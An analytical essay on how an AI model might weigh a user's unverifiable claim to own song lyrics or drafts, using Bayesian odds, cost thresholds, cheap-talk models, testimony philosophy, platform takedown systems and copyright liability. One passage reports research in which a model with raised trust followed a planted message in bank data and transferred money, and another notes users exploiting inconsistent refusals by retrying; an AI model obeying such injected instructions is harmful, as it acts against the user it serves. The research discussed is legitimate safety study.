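An assistant could treat "I wrote it" as evidence. On this view, the claim should raise the assistant's estimate that the user is entitled only to the extent that entitled users are more likely than others to make it. A statement that songwriters often make and other people rarely make should therefore count for a lot. Whether the resulting estimate is high enough for the assistant to help depends on how bad it would be to help a user who isn't entitled or to refuse one who is.

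Anthropic holds a general version of this view, despite its flat ban on lyrics. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that works best across all of them. In an interview with Lawfare, Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, discusses why Anthropic chose virtue ethics, which relies on good character and judgement, over rigid rules. The September paragraph on lyrics is a rigid rule, so a songwriter might get a different answer from a model guided only by the constitution.

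*Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, applies part of the same reasoning to requests for help with hacking. Its framework rates each request on five properties, with three levels for each, including how much the answer would improve the user's defences and how often legitimate users would send such a request. The rating is based more on the content of the request than on what the user says about it, which suits hacking better than copyright.

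### How far a claim should move the estimate

The calculation is easiest in odds. If 20 people in 1,000 are entitled to something, the odds that any one of them is entitled are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how much more often entitled users make a claim than users who are not entitled. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

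The prior odds are the odds before the user makes the claim, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for song lyrics from memory. Twenty of them own the song they ask for, and 18 of those 20 say so. Of the other 980, 49 falsely claim to own it. Owners therefore make the claim 90% of the time and non-owners 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 18. Of the 67 people who make the claim, 18 own the song. The claim therefore raises the probability of ownership from 2% to 27%, a large increase, but most people who make it still don't own the song.

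If the others learn that making the claim works, and 490 of them (50%) now make it, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.8 and only 3.5% of the claims are true.

Pasted drafts are different because most people who paste one in are working on their own writing. Suppose 950 of 1,000 such users own the draft and 855 of them say so, while 25 of the other 50 falsely claim to own it. Then 855 of the 880 claims are true, or about 97%.

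| Invented case, 1,000 users each | Owners | True claims | False claims | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled lyrics, few people claim falsely | 20 | 18 | 49 | 18 | 27% |
| Recalled lyrics, claiming is known to work | 20 | 18 | 490 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Pasted drafts | 950 | 855 | 25 | 1.8 | 97% |

Once everyone knows that claiming works, the likelihood ratio is the same for the pasted drafts as for the lyrics. But the chance that the claim is true is 97% for the drafts and 3.5% for the lyrics, because the people asking are so different. The claim also adds little for drafts. The chance that a user owned the draft was already 95% before any claim, and even among the 120 users who say nothing, 95 (79%) own theirs. OpenAI's presumption about supplied text fits these figures well.

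False claims include honest mistakes. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studies when assistants rely on user statements they cannot verify. It borrows from management research the idea that trustworthiness consists of ability (competence), benevolence and integrity. A songwriter who has forgotten that she signed her rights away has integrity but lacks ability on this point. The formula groups her with liars because it measures only how often the claim is true.

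### How sure the assistant needs to be

Let B be the benefit of helping an entitled user and H the harm of helping one who is not entitled, both measured against refusing. If the probability that the user is entitled is p, helping is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, while refusing is worth zero. Helping is therefore better when

p > H / (H + B)

If the harm is three times the benefit (H = 3B), the assistant should help only when it is more than 75% sure. If the harm is a quarter of the benefit (H = B/4), the threshold is 20%. A claim to own recalled lyrics that is true 27% of the time meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. Pasted drafts meet both, even if the user makes no claim.

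H covers only the harm that the assistant adds. If nine out of ten people whom the assistant refuses would find the same lyrics on a website a minute later, H falls from 3B to 0.3B, and the threshold falls from 75% to 23%. Mowshowitz makes this kind of argument in his complaint about the *Ghostbusters* lyrics.

But free availability also reduces the benefit, because the songwriter can find her lyrics online too. If it cut B by nine tenths as well, the ratio of harm to benefit would stay the same and so would the threshold, although neither mistake would matter much. Availability lowers the threshold only when it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. The clearest case is text that the user has pasted in, since a thief already has the poem but its author still needs it proofread.

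The assistant can also help in part. Lasnier and colleagues built 2,000 example conversations, each with one answer that relies on the user's claim and another that completes the same request without relying on it. They write that distrust "is not refusal." OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2025, when it replaced its earlier refusal style with "safe completion", which it expects to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful.

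Partial help changes both the benefit and the harm that set the threshold. Suppose again that H = 3B, and that the assistant could quote two lines of the song and describe the rest verse by verse. Say this gives an owner half of the full benefit, 0.5B, and does a twentieth of the full harm, 0.15B. This partial answer is better than refusing when p is above 0.15/0.65, or 23%. Printing the whole song is better than the partial answer only when p is above 85%, since the remaining lines would add 0.5B of benefit and 2.85B of harm. If p is 27%, the partial answer is the best of the three options, although an assistant that could only print the whole song or refuse would have to refuse. An analysis of the song's themes, which OpenAI's model offers, does almost no harm, so it is worth giving to anybody.

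### One response for everyone who sends the same message

An assistant cannot tell apart users who send the same message in the same circumstances, so it is in effect choosing one policy for all of them. Anthropic's constitution draws this conclusion and has Claude decline some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to hurt people. It has Claude carry out other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because little is at stake.

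These instructions correspond to very different values of H. Refusing everyone because one user in a thousand means harm makes sense only if H is at least 999 times B, which may be true of help with a biological weapon. Helping even when most users mean harm makes sense only if H is smaller than B. Help with a song lyric is closer to the harmless end, but how close depends on how much a rights holder loses from each copy, which publishers and their critics dispute.

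A policy also changes who sends the message. At the lower threshold of 20%, the assistant should accept claims that are true 27% of the time. Once it does, people learn that the claim works, false claims multiply, and the share that are true falls to 3.5%. Accepting all 508 claims would then bring 18B of benefit and 122.5B of harm. With 18 honest claimants, the policy does more good than harm only while there are fewer than 72 false ones. At the 75% threshold, there must be fewer than six. A company therefore has to judge the policy by the claims it will attract after a month in public use, which may be very different from those it received on the first day.

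A policy of giving everyone the same partial answer avoids this problem. If a user gets two lines and a description whether or not she says she wrote the song, nobody gains by lying, and the few people who still make the claim are more likely to be telling the truth. The drawback is that the real songwriter also gains nothing by saying she wrote it.

### When costless words carry information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without expense or penalty and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who does not, where the receiver's decision affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, even if she knows the exact value.

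To see why, suppose a choir's licence covers some share of a songbook, and every share from none to all is equally likely. The assistant wants to reproduce exactly the licensed share, but the choir director wants a tenth of the book more than that. If the assistant believed exact figures, a director with a licence for half the book would say 60%. The assistant would learn to discount what directors told it, and directors would inflate their figures further.

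The director can still be truthful about one rough distinction, whether the licence covers less or more than 30% of the book, and the assistant can respond with the midpoint of that range, either 15% or 65% of the book. A director whose licence covers exactly 30% would like 40%, which is equally far from both, so she gains nothing by choosing one answer over the other. Directors whose licences cover less than 30% prefer the smaller amount, and those whose licences cover more prefer the larger, so all of them tell the truth. If they wanted a quarter of the book beyond what they had licensed, the assistant would learn nothing from anything they said.

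How much cheap talk can convey therefore depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject, the sender can reveal everything when sender and receiver have common interests, but the sender's words are no better than babbling when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A teacher who asks whether she may print a poem in a school magazine wants the correct answer, and misstating her country would only get her a wrong one, so her claim to be in Dublin is informative even though it is cheap talk.

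People who ask for a song's lyrics want them whether or not they own the song. If just saying "I wrote it" gets them the lyrics, owners and non-owners both have reason to say it. When everybody does, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the assistant's estimate that the user owns the song returns to 2%, as if nobody had made the claim. This is the worry that the claim would work as a password, stated in terms of game theory.

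People do not behave quite like the senders in these models. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, review laboratory experiments on cheap talk, which have often found that senders tell the truth more than the theory predicts. Many people dislike lying, which gives them a small reason to avoid false statements even when nobody can punish them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and statements that people can withhold but cannot fake at the other. Most users who are tempted to claim a song as their own probably fall between the two, and a penalty for false claims would move them further from cheap talk. But they may be less reluctant to lie to software than to a person, and copying a sentence from a forum hardly feels like lying.

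### Whether a person's word is a reason to believe it

The formula requires a figure for how reliable people's claims are. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs any evidence of reliability before believing what someone says. David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony deserves belief only because experience shows that reports usually turn out to be true. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe others, and that children could never learn if they waited for proof that adults were reliable.

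The modern debate follows the same lines. C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume in 1992 that nobody has checked more than a small part of what others have told them, and that most of what we call experience comes from other people's reports. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person may accept an intelligible statement presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Elizabeth Fricker replied in 1994 that such views excuse gullibility, and that a listener should watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or incompetent.

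Under Burge's principle, an assistant can accept a user's claim to have written a pasted poem unless something counts against it, such as another poet's name at the bottom or the model's memory of having seen the poem in print. Under Fricker's principle, the assistant has to look for such signs before accepting the claim. This is hard because the assistant can't see the user's face or hear their tone of voice, and may have only just met them.

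The two principles often lead to the same answer. Neither supports believing a stranger who claims to own a hit song, because almost no one who asks for a hit's lyrics owns the song, and that is a strong reason for doubt. Both support believing most people who paste in an unknown draft. The principles differ when the assistant has no idea how often such claims are true, as with the organist who has a hymn from an obscure 1887 hymnal. Burge's principle lets the assistant take her word for the date, while Fricker's might have it ask for the title page, which would take her little effort to provide.

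By default, OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. If someone types only "legal insider trading", the model should explain how company insiders can lawfully trade their own company's shares. This default is about interpreting what the user means, and it doesn't require the model to believe a factual claim that would allow it to provide something it otherwise has to withhold.

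The philosophers are also arguing about belief, whereas the assistant has to act. A bank clerk may be sure of a customer's identity and still ask for her passport, because the rare mistake would be expensive. Lasnier and colleagues capture this difference by defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. If a rights holder would lose three times as much from a false claim as the user would gain from a true one, an assistant that is 70% convinced should decline, and it can do so without accusing the user of lying.

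### Unknown rates, uneven answers and little-known works

The most obvious objection is that nobody has measured the base rates. There are no published figures for how many people who ask for a song's lyrics own the song, or how many of the rest would claim to. Irregular concedes the same weakness in its own framework, calling estimates of legitimate use "inherently subjective". A model that gives a 27% chance may simply be making a guess look more precise than it is.

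Defenders can reply that the assistant rarely needs a precise figure. With a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and a threshold of 75%, it should accept the claim only if more than 62.5% of the people who make that kind of request have the rights. Nobody thinks that most people who ask for the words of a hit song own it, and it would be surprising if fewer than two thirds of people correcting pasted drafts owned them, so in both cases a wide range of guesses gives the same answer. Flat rules depend on guesses too, since presuming that everyone has the rights makes sense only if most people do or if mistakes do little harm. The reply is weaker for claims such as a choir's licence for a particular arrangement, where a reasonable guess could be 20% or 80%. The companies could improve guesses like these by following up a sample of real conversations, with users' consent.

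B and H raise a similar difficulty because somebody has to choose them. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. If a company counts its own legal risk as part of H, the threshold can rise from 20% to 75% without any change in what the songwriter gains or the publisher loses. That may be reasonable for a business, but it differs from calculating what would be best for everyone the response affects.

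Judgement can also vary from one conversation to the next. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for identical actions, because the opening words differed. A user who is refused can exploit such variation by trying again, while an honest songwriter who accepts the first refusal does not get the lyrics. If an assistant accepts a false claim one time in five, someone who makes that claim in five new conversations has a 67% chance of getting the lyrics at least once.

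On this view "I wrote it" is evidence, so a change in a request's opening words should sometimes change the answer. It is a mistake, though, for an assistant to react to words that entitled and unentitled users are equally likely to write. OpenAI gives a further reason for settling such questions in advance. It says that deriving every answer from general principles as requests arrive would be impractical and would make a model's behaviour less predictable for users.

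The best reply is to do the weighing beforehand. A company could estimate the figures for each broad type of request and choose a response, so that the model only has to recognise the type. This would lead to a policy very close to OpenAI's presumption for pasted drafts and close to Anthropic's refusal for hit songs. The two policies then seem to suit different types of request, and they conflict only where one company applies its own too widely, as Anthropic arguably does with a songwriter's own lines.

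Developers may also be able to adjust how readily a model relies on users' claims. Lasnier and colleagues increased and decreased this reliance in six models by training small changes to their internal activity. In one test, an assistant reviewing bank transactions came across a planted message telling it to send money. It made the transfer when trust was turned up, but ignored the message and finished the user's task when trust was turned down. In tests like this one, however, the researchers applied the change to everything the assistant read from users and tools. This resembles moving the threshold. Turning trust up would make the model more willing to accept claims from songwriters and impostors alike, without making it easier to tell them apart.

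Little-known works pose a problem of fairness. Suppose a student writes a song and posts it online for her friends, and only 40 people, including her, ask an assistant for the words. With the original likelihood ratio of 18, her claim has a 32% chance of being true. If a hit attracts a million requests and one comes from its author, the same claim has about a one in 56,000 chance of being true. An assistant that used the 2% average for every song would be far too trusting about hits and too suspicious of the student. It may have little choice, because it often knows nothing about her song, including how obscure it is.

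The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credit than she deserves. An assistant could commit a version of it by treating polished English, or a name it recognises, as a sign of honesty. Defenders can answer that the assistant should count only evidence connected with the work, such as earlier drafts, a contract, or the text itself, and ignore how the user comes across. This would remove only some of the unfairness, since established writers are more likely to have contracts.

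It also sets a demanding standard. To raise the probability that a claim about recalled lyrics is true from 3.5% to 75%, the assistant would need further evidence of a kind that true claimants are about 82 times as likely to produce as false ones. Repeating the claim more firmly would not be enough. A signed contract or a dated draft might be, unless false claimants can produce one just as easily, and any of them can now ask an AI assistant to write one.

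## The view that checking belongs to the service, not the model

A model can read a contract that a user uploads but cannot call the publisher who supposedly signed it, whereas the company that runs the service can. People who hold the fourth view conclude that the service should establish rights before the conversation, by collecting proof or at least an attestation (a formal statement of one's rights that may carry a penalty if it is false). It would then pass the result to the model, for example as a line in the system prompt stating that this account belongs to the writer of fourteen named songs. The model could rely on that line and disregard whatever the user typed about rights in the chat.

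A service has accounts that outlast a single conversation, staff who can wait three days for a reply, and the power to close an account. Websites that host or sell other people's uploads have used these advantages for decades, and their experience is the best guide to what checks on copyright and permission claims catch and miss.

### Notice and counter-notice

Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a website can avoid paying damages for infringing material its users upload if it cooperates with copyright owners. The Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains the procedure. Whether an AI company can use the same protection for text its own model writes is a separate question of liability.

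Suppose a songwriter finds her song in a stranger's video. She sends the site a signed notice that identifies the song and the video and gives her contact details. She doesn't need to have registered the copyright. She states that the notice is accurate and that she believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. She swears under penalty of perjury only that she owns the copyright or may act for the owner.

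The site must then quickly remove the video and tell the uploader. If he believes in good faith that the site removed it through a mistake or misidentification, perhaps because he has a licence, he can swear to this in a counter-notice. He must also give his name, address and telephone number, and agree that a federal court may hear a case against him. The site must restore the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the songwriter reports that she has sued. If either of them knowingly makes a false statement about whether the video infringes, that person may have to pay the other's damages and legal fees.

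The site acts on the latest formal statement and leaves the question of who owns the song to a court, which rarely hears the case. YouTube reports that fewer than 1% of the counter-notices for removals in the second half of 2023 led to a lawsuit.

The penalties are also weaker in practice than on paper. Loren (2011) observed in the *Wake Forest Law Review* that people had brought few claims for misrepresentation and that most sites made counter-notices hard to use. YouTube accepted fewer than a quarter of the counter-notices in that half-year. It had good reason to reject some, such as one from an uploader whose only defence was that he had credited the owner. But YouTube also checks whether uploaders have clearly explained their right to use the material, so it still decides which statements to accept, even though it says it has no power to judge ownership.

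An AI service couldn't simply copy this procedure. A songwriter can find a public video that uses her lyrics and complain about it, but she won't see a private chat in which an assistant recites them. Users also won't wait 14 business days to have a poem proofread. The service would have to collect the sworn statement from the user before the assistant answers, without an owner's complaint to prompt it.

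### Permission emails and reversion letters

Wikimedia Commons, the library of free pictures and recordings that Wikipedia draws on, requires uploaders to show that a file is in the public domain or that its owner has released it under a suitable licence (*Project scope/Evidence*). Someone who uploads her own unpublished holiday photograph need only state that she took it and is the sole owner, but volunteers may want more evidence if the picture looks professional or has appeared elsewhere without a free licence.

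Wikimedia Commons' *Volunteer Response Team* asks the copyright owner to send an email that identifies the exact file and names a specific free licence, including the version number. "I allow Wikipedia to reuse my photos" is too vague. The email should come from an address that volunteers can connect with the work, such as one listed on the photographer's website. A volunteer reviews the email, marks the file as cleared and archives the correspondence under a ticket number so that others can re-examine it. The English-language backlog is about three days.

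A successful check shows that somebody who controls an address connected with the work agreed to the licence, but not that this person still had the right to grant it. Wikimedia Commons' policy, *Project scope/Precautionary principle*, is to delete a file when significant doubt remains. That strictness suits a library that offers each file to everyone, including for commercial use, because a mistake can spread widely. It would be a poor fit for proofreading a poem, because the corrected text goes back to one person who already had the poem.

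Amazon runs similar checks for Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service. An author declares either that she holds the necessary rights or that the book is in the public domain. According to Amazon KDP's *Publishing Public Domain Content*, the company may then ask for proof. If its store already has a free edition, Amazon will publish another only with an original translation, annotations or at least ten illustrations, so even a proven claim doesn't guarantee publication.

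Wealthy Affiliate's *Public Domain Title Preparation for KDP Amazon Challenges* includes one self-publisher's answers to such a request. The book was a treatise on prayer by Alphonsus Liguori, who died in 1787, in a translation published in Ireland in 1834. The self-publisher linked to a scan, but the translator appears only as "A Catholic Clergyman", with no known date of death. The date hardly matters, because under a term of life plus seventy years, the works of authors who died in 1955 or earlier are in the public domain, and anyone old enough to translate a book in 1834 had died by then. A person can see this at once, but a web form that requires the date might block the book.

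Amazon KDP's *Intellectual Property Rights Frequently Asked Questions* lists the documents that Amazon accepts as proof of rights to a book that has been on sale before. An author can send a letter confirming that her old publisher's rights have reverted to her, or a signed agreement showing that the publisher never had the rights for this format or territory. A new publisher can supply an email from the address on the old publisher's official website. Amazon is right not to accept the book's own copyright page as enough, because that page is only a claim by the person whose rights are in question. Amazon usually replies within five business days, and someone who uploads a book without the rights can lose royalties and standing with the company.

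### Content ID and its errors

YouTube's Content ID automates most of this work. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their music or films, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it does what the owner has chosen in advance, which is to block the video, track its audience or send the owner its advertising revenue. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that only 4,454 rights holders made those claims, and that they chose the revenue over 90% of the time.

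Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of the claims, but Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) found in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* that more of the claims were wrong than this rate might suggest. Their paper is a preliminary draft for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation of economists. They made 15,740 blank videos with music whose legal status they had established, uploaded them privately, and recorded which ones Content ID flagged.

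In a sample of 4,000 commercial recordings under copyright, Content ID flagged 55% and identified the right work for 98% of those it flagged. It flagged about 90% of recordings from the major labels but only about half of the others. Not every unflagged recording is an error, because some owners have no access to Content ID and others may choose not to use it.

Another sample had 790 recordings of classical pieces in the public domain. The performers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences that make them ineligible for Content ID, but Content ID flagged 45% of them anyway. It usually recognised the composition, but every claim pointed to somebody else's recording of it. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims. In one case involving LatinAutorPerf or its affiliates, a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, was credited to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945.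 The researchers consider the pattern consistent with copyfraud, the false assertion of copyright over works that nobody owns.

The last sample tested the effect of national borders, using 630 compositions that were still protected in the European Union but not always in the United States. Of the claims on works unprotected in the United States, 49% applied there anyway, compared with 62% of claims on works still protected there. Owners seem to enter one territory for a composer's whole catalogue, and YouTube doesn't require an expiry date.

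Classical music is a hard test, since many performances of one piece sound alike, so 45% is not the error rate for YouTube as a whole. But the audit distinguishes recognising music, which Content ID does very well, from establishing who may use it, which Content ID does poorly because it depends on what supposed owners have typed into a database. An AI company that attached a similar filter to its assistant could expect it to recognise "Jolene" but not to establish whether the user had a licence.

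The low dispute rate is weak evidence that the claims were right, and an uploader's success in a dispute is not much stronger evidence that a claim was wrong. Uploaders won 67% of disputes in 2025, but they win whenever the claimant fails to answer within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study in which 21 of 29 disputes ended because the claimant didn't answer in time.

### Attestations and consent checks in AI services

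Amazon has already applied this approach to an AI product. Amazon KDP's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Kindle Translate* (2025) cover a service that translates self-published books by machine. The author must hold the translation rights, and the book must already be on sale and must not consist mainly of public-domain text. The request is like that of a chat user who pastes in a chapter and asks for it in Spanish, except that a contract governs it. Amazon knows whose account is involved, controls the royalties, and may have checked the book when it first went on sale. But the terms describe no separate check of the translation rights, so an author who sold her Spanish rights years ago and forgot could still get a Spanish edition.

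Image and music tools often rely only on a box that users tick to confirm that they have the rights to a photograph or melody they upload. The tick shows that someone using the account accepted the statement on a particular date, but not that they read it or that it was true.

Companies can check voices and faces more directly. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, has required customers who want its most faithful clones to read a text aloud so that it can compare the speaker with the uploaded samples. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, people had to record themselves before the app would put their likeness into videos. Such a check is strong evidence that the person depicted took part, unless someone fools it with a convincing fake. It doesn't establish that the person would agree to every later use. A similar check wouldn't work for copyright, because a songwriter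 can't prove on camera that she wrote a song.

YouTube mostly handles likenesses after a video is uploaded. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that creators can contest a claim by citing explicit consent, meaning documented and verified permission from the person shown. They can also argue that the video is parody or in the public interest, that it isn't altered or AI-made, or that the person doesn't appear in it. YouTube has not said who reviews these disputes or how long a review takes. Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the company can also now detect AI-simulated singing voices, but detection doesn't establish whether the singer approved the use.

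A service can avoid asking users at all by obtaining the rights itself. If a company licenses a catalogue of lyrics for display in its assistant, a karaoke singer and the songwriter can both get the words, and neither has a reason to lie. This works only within the terms of the contract. A choir with its own licence for an arrangement outside the catalogue gains nothing, and users may not learn what else they may do with the material. YouTube offers something similar, AI-generated instrumentals that creators can swap in for a song that has received a copyright claim. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, notes that the company hasn't explained who owns the tracks.

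Business customers can also state permissions in the system prompt. Suppose a publisher of school songbooks builds a rehearsal tool on an AI company's model and writes that it has licensed all 300 songs. The AI company has a contract with the publisher, so it knows whom to hold responsible if the statement is false. But the model receives only a sentence that any developer could have written, and in OpenAI's library example the developer's statement was not enough. The statement would carry more weight if the AI company inspected the licence and marked the account itself, somewhere the developer could not edit. Someone would still have to check that the licence covers text produced by a model and not just printed songbooks.

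### Why a signed statement can be better evidence

Unlike a claim typed into a chat, a false attestation can have consequences for the user, provided that the service records it, ties it to an identifiable person and can punish her if the lie is discovered. Signing carries little risk for an honest owner, but a dishonest user has to weigh what she would gain against the size of the penalty and the chance of suffering it.

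Suppose a user values her account at $200 and the company closes the accounts of one in fifty users who make false statements. Her expected loss is $4, which is probably more than anyone would pay for lyrics that are free on other websites. It would not deter someone who expected to earn $5,000 from an unauthorised translation of a novel. The form therefore works best where the harm is smallest, unless the company raises the penalty or checks valuable requests more closely. It does not deter users who can open a new free account under an invented name.

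The invented example of recalled lyrics, with 18 true claims and 490 false ones, shows how much deterrence an attestation needs. If a signed form deters 90% of the false claimants, 49 remain and only 27% of the remaining claims are true. If it deters 99%, about five remain and 78% are true, just above a threshold of 75%.

YouTube's figures suggest that an oath alone doesn't prevent false claims. Anyone can use its public form to request removals, and in 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6% of requests made that way to be likely false assertions of ownership. The true share may be higher, since reviewers can miss some. The rate was more than ten times that of YouTube's other removal tools, which are open to fewer people. Users of those tools had more to lose, but they were also often businesses with large catalogues, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the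 penalty and how much to the selection of users.

Automation weakens the oath further, because it removes the moment when a person signing the form may pause over the word "perjury". Google Search processed 5 billion takedown requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, and Link-Busters, a company working for book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion of the web addresses in them.

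### Delay, privacy and missing paperwork

Every extra step drives away some honest users, which makes the service less useful and the remaining claims less likely to be true. If the form that deters 99% of false claimants also deters six of the 18 real songwriters, only 71% of the remaining claims are true, and the assistant is back below the threshold. Supporters of checking can answer that most requests need no form. Proofreading a pasted draft does so little harm that the service can do it without asking about permission, and a songwriter who wants her lyrics recited could register her catalogue once. Wikimedia Commons similarly lets regular contributors have volunteers note that a particular account may license their future uploads.

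Privacy is harder to protect. An uploader who sends a counter-notice gives his home address to a stranger who has accused him of infringement. The Wikimedia Foundation warns that it cannot guarantee that what people send to its volunteers will stay confidential. A poet who publishes under a pseudonym, or a woman writing about a violent former husband, may reasonably refuse to attach her legal name to a draft. A society that collects royalties for songwriters could limit what the AI company learns by telling it only whether an account belongs to a member, but this would help only members, and somebody would have to build the system.

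A strict rule would be hardest on people without paperwork. A man whose friend told him over lunch that he could set her poem to music has nothing to upload, and neither does a teenager with a song on her phone, while a publisher has records. An attestation helps because it can replace documents, and a teenager can sign one too. But courts often won't enforce contracts against minors, so the service could do little to her beyond closing her account. Accepting her signature would still be sensible for unpublished work, which is where Commons accepts an uploader's word.

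### When the supposed owner is wrong

A service that accepts formal claims will also receive false ones from people who want to stop lawful uses. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes how this happened to Samantha Shokin, who recorded a Bulgarian folk song during the pandemic and later put it on YouTube. The song is in the public domain and the recording is her own. In October 2026 YouTube removed the video because a company, Media Nov Records, claimed to own it. YouTube refused both of her counter-notices, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov.

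Neither company answered her messages. When a reporter wrote to Media Nov, it dropped the claim within minutes, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company's explanation was that the video had received no views, but it had received 125,000.

One case doesn't establish how often this happens. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analyses 135 videos in which YouTube creators complain about false claims, but these don't establish it either, because the people who make such videos are those with a grievance. Careless claims can do as much damage as dishonest ones. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover to Content ID as if it were the channel's own. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage,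 including NASA's.

An AI service could reproduce the problem by letting publishers register songs that its assistant must not recite. If an entry were false, the assistant would turn away the real songwriter, because her claim would contradict a record that looked more official. YouTube addresses this problem by restricting its most powerful tool to a few thousand approved partners. But this excludes many independent musicians, and Arnórsson and colleagues found suspect claims even among those with access. They suggest letting small rights holders search for copies of their work, but requiring stronger proof before anyone can block those copies or collect money from them.

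For an assistant, that could mean treating a publisher's entry as a reason to ask the user for a signed statement, and refusing only after the publisher had proved its ownership. The songwriter could then overcome a false entry by signing, much as a counter-notice is supposed to work. Shokin signed two, so the service would also need an employee with the time to read them and the authority to overrule the database.

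## Who is liable when the user's claim is false

If a user falsely says she wrote a song and the assistant prints the lyrics, the company behind the assistant can't escape liability in the United States just by showing that it believed her. If a court decides that the company made the copy, an honest and reasonable mistake can still reduce the damages. If the court decides that the user made it, the company is probably not liable unless it intended people to use its service for infringement. American courts have not settled whether the company or the user makes the copy when an assistant recites lyrics on request. A German court has decided that the company is responsible.

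If only users are liable for their false claims, a company risks little by presuming that they have the rights, but if the company is liable too, refusing to take their word is easier to defend. A user's claim matters only to liability for outputs. Many copyright suits against AI companies also challenge the copying done for training, but the company finished that copying before the user typed anything, so her claim cannot excuse it.

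### Innocence reduces the damages, not the liability

Direct infringement means doing something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or adapting the work, without permission or a legal exception. According to Reese, in *Innocent Infringement in U.S. Copyright Law*, a defendant's state of mind has clearly been irrelevant to liability for it since 1931. The US Copyright Office's *Wihtol v. Crow* summarises a 1962 case in which Nelson Crow had made and distributed an arrangement of the song "My God and I" without permission. The trial judge excused him because he had not meant to infringe, but the appeals court reversed the decision, holding that his innocent intent made no difference.

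An infringer's state of mind can affect how much it has to pay. Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can seek either her actual losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which a court sets within a range without proof of loss. The normal range is $750 to $30,000 for each work. For wilful infringement, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing, the court may award as little as $200.

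If each false claim concerned a different song and one in 1,000 led to a suit that the company lost, each false claim would cost the company an average of 20 cents at the lowest figure, $30 at the normal maximum and $150 at the wilful maximum. A company that takes these stakes into account would therefore set very different thresholds for accepting claims, depending on how a court is likely to see its conduct.

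A user's claim helps to show that the company was not aware of the infringement, but it does less to show that the company had no reason to suspect it. A model that can recite "Jolene" has usually also learned who wrote it, and a publisher's lawyer would ask why the company ignored that. The law hasn't settled whether a company is treated as knowing what its model has learned, but the argument is easiest to make about famous songs. A copyright notice makes the company's position worse, since an infringer who had access to a published copy with a proper notice generally can't have damages reduced by claiming that the infringement was innocent.

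A copyright owner can usually claim statutory damages only if she registered the work before the infringement began. Large music publishers register their songs, but a writing-group member whose friend pastes her chapters into an assistant probably hasn't registered them. She could still register them and sue, but only for losses she can prove, which may be close to nothing. The risk of large damages therefore comes mostly from well-known commercial works, which are also the ones a model is most likely to recognise.

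### A photo shop that made its customers sign

Photo shops faced the same problem decades before AI companies, when customers brought in prints and asked for copies. Olan Mills ran more than 1,000 portrait studios in the United States and kept the copyright in its portraits. In 1986 it discovered that Linn Photo, which developed film and reproduced photographs, was copying those portraits. Olan Mills asked Linn Photo to stop.

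The next year Olan Mills photographed some of its employees and their families, registered the copyright in four of the pictures, and sent a private investigator to Linn Photo posing as an ordinary customer. He ordered copies on four occasions. Linn Photo made them, even though the prints had clear copyright notices.

For at least three of the copies, the investigator had to sign a "Permission to Copy Agreement". In it he declared "I am the owner of this photograph" and stated that he had not given anyone else permission "to copyright" it. He also confirmed that the copy was for his personal use and agreed to indemnify Linn Photo, meaning he would cover its losses from any liability for making the copy.

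The trial judge sided with the shop, reasoning that the investigator was working for Olan Mills and so had in effect given the studio's permission by ordering the copies. The judge also enforced the indemnity and ordered Olan Mills to pay the shop's legal fees.

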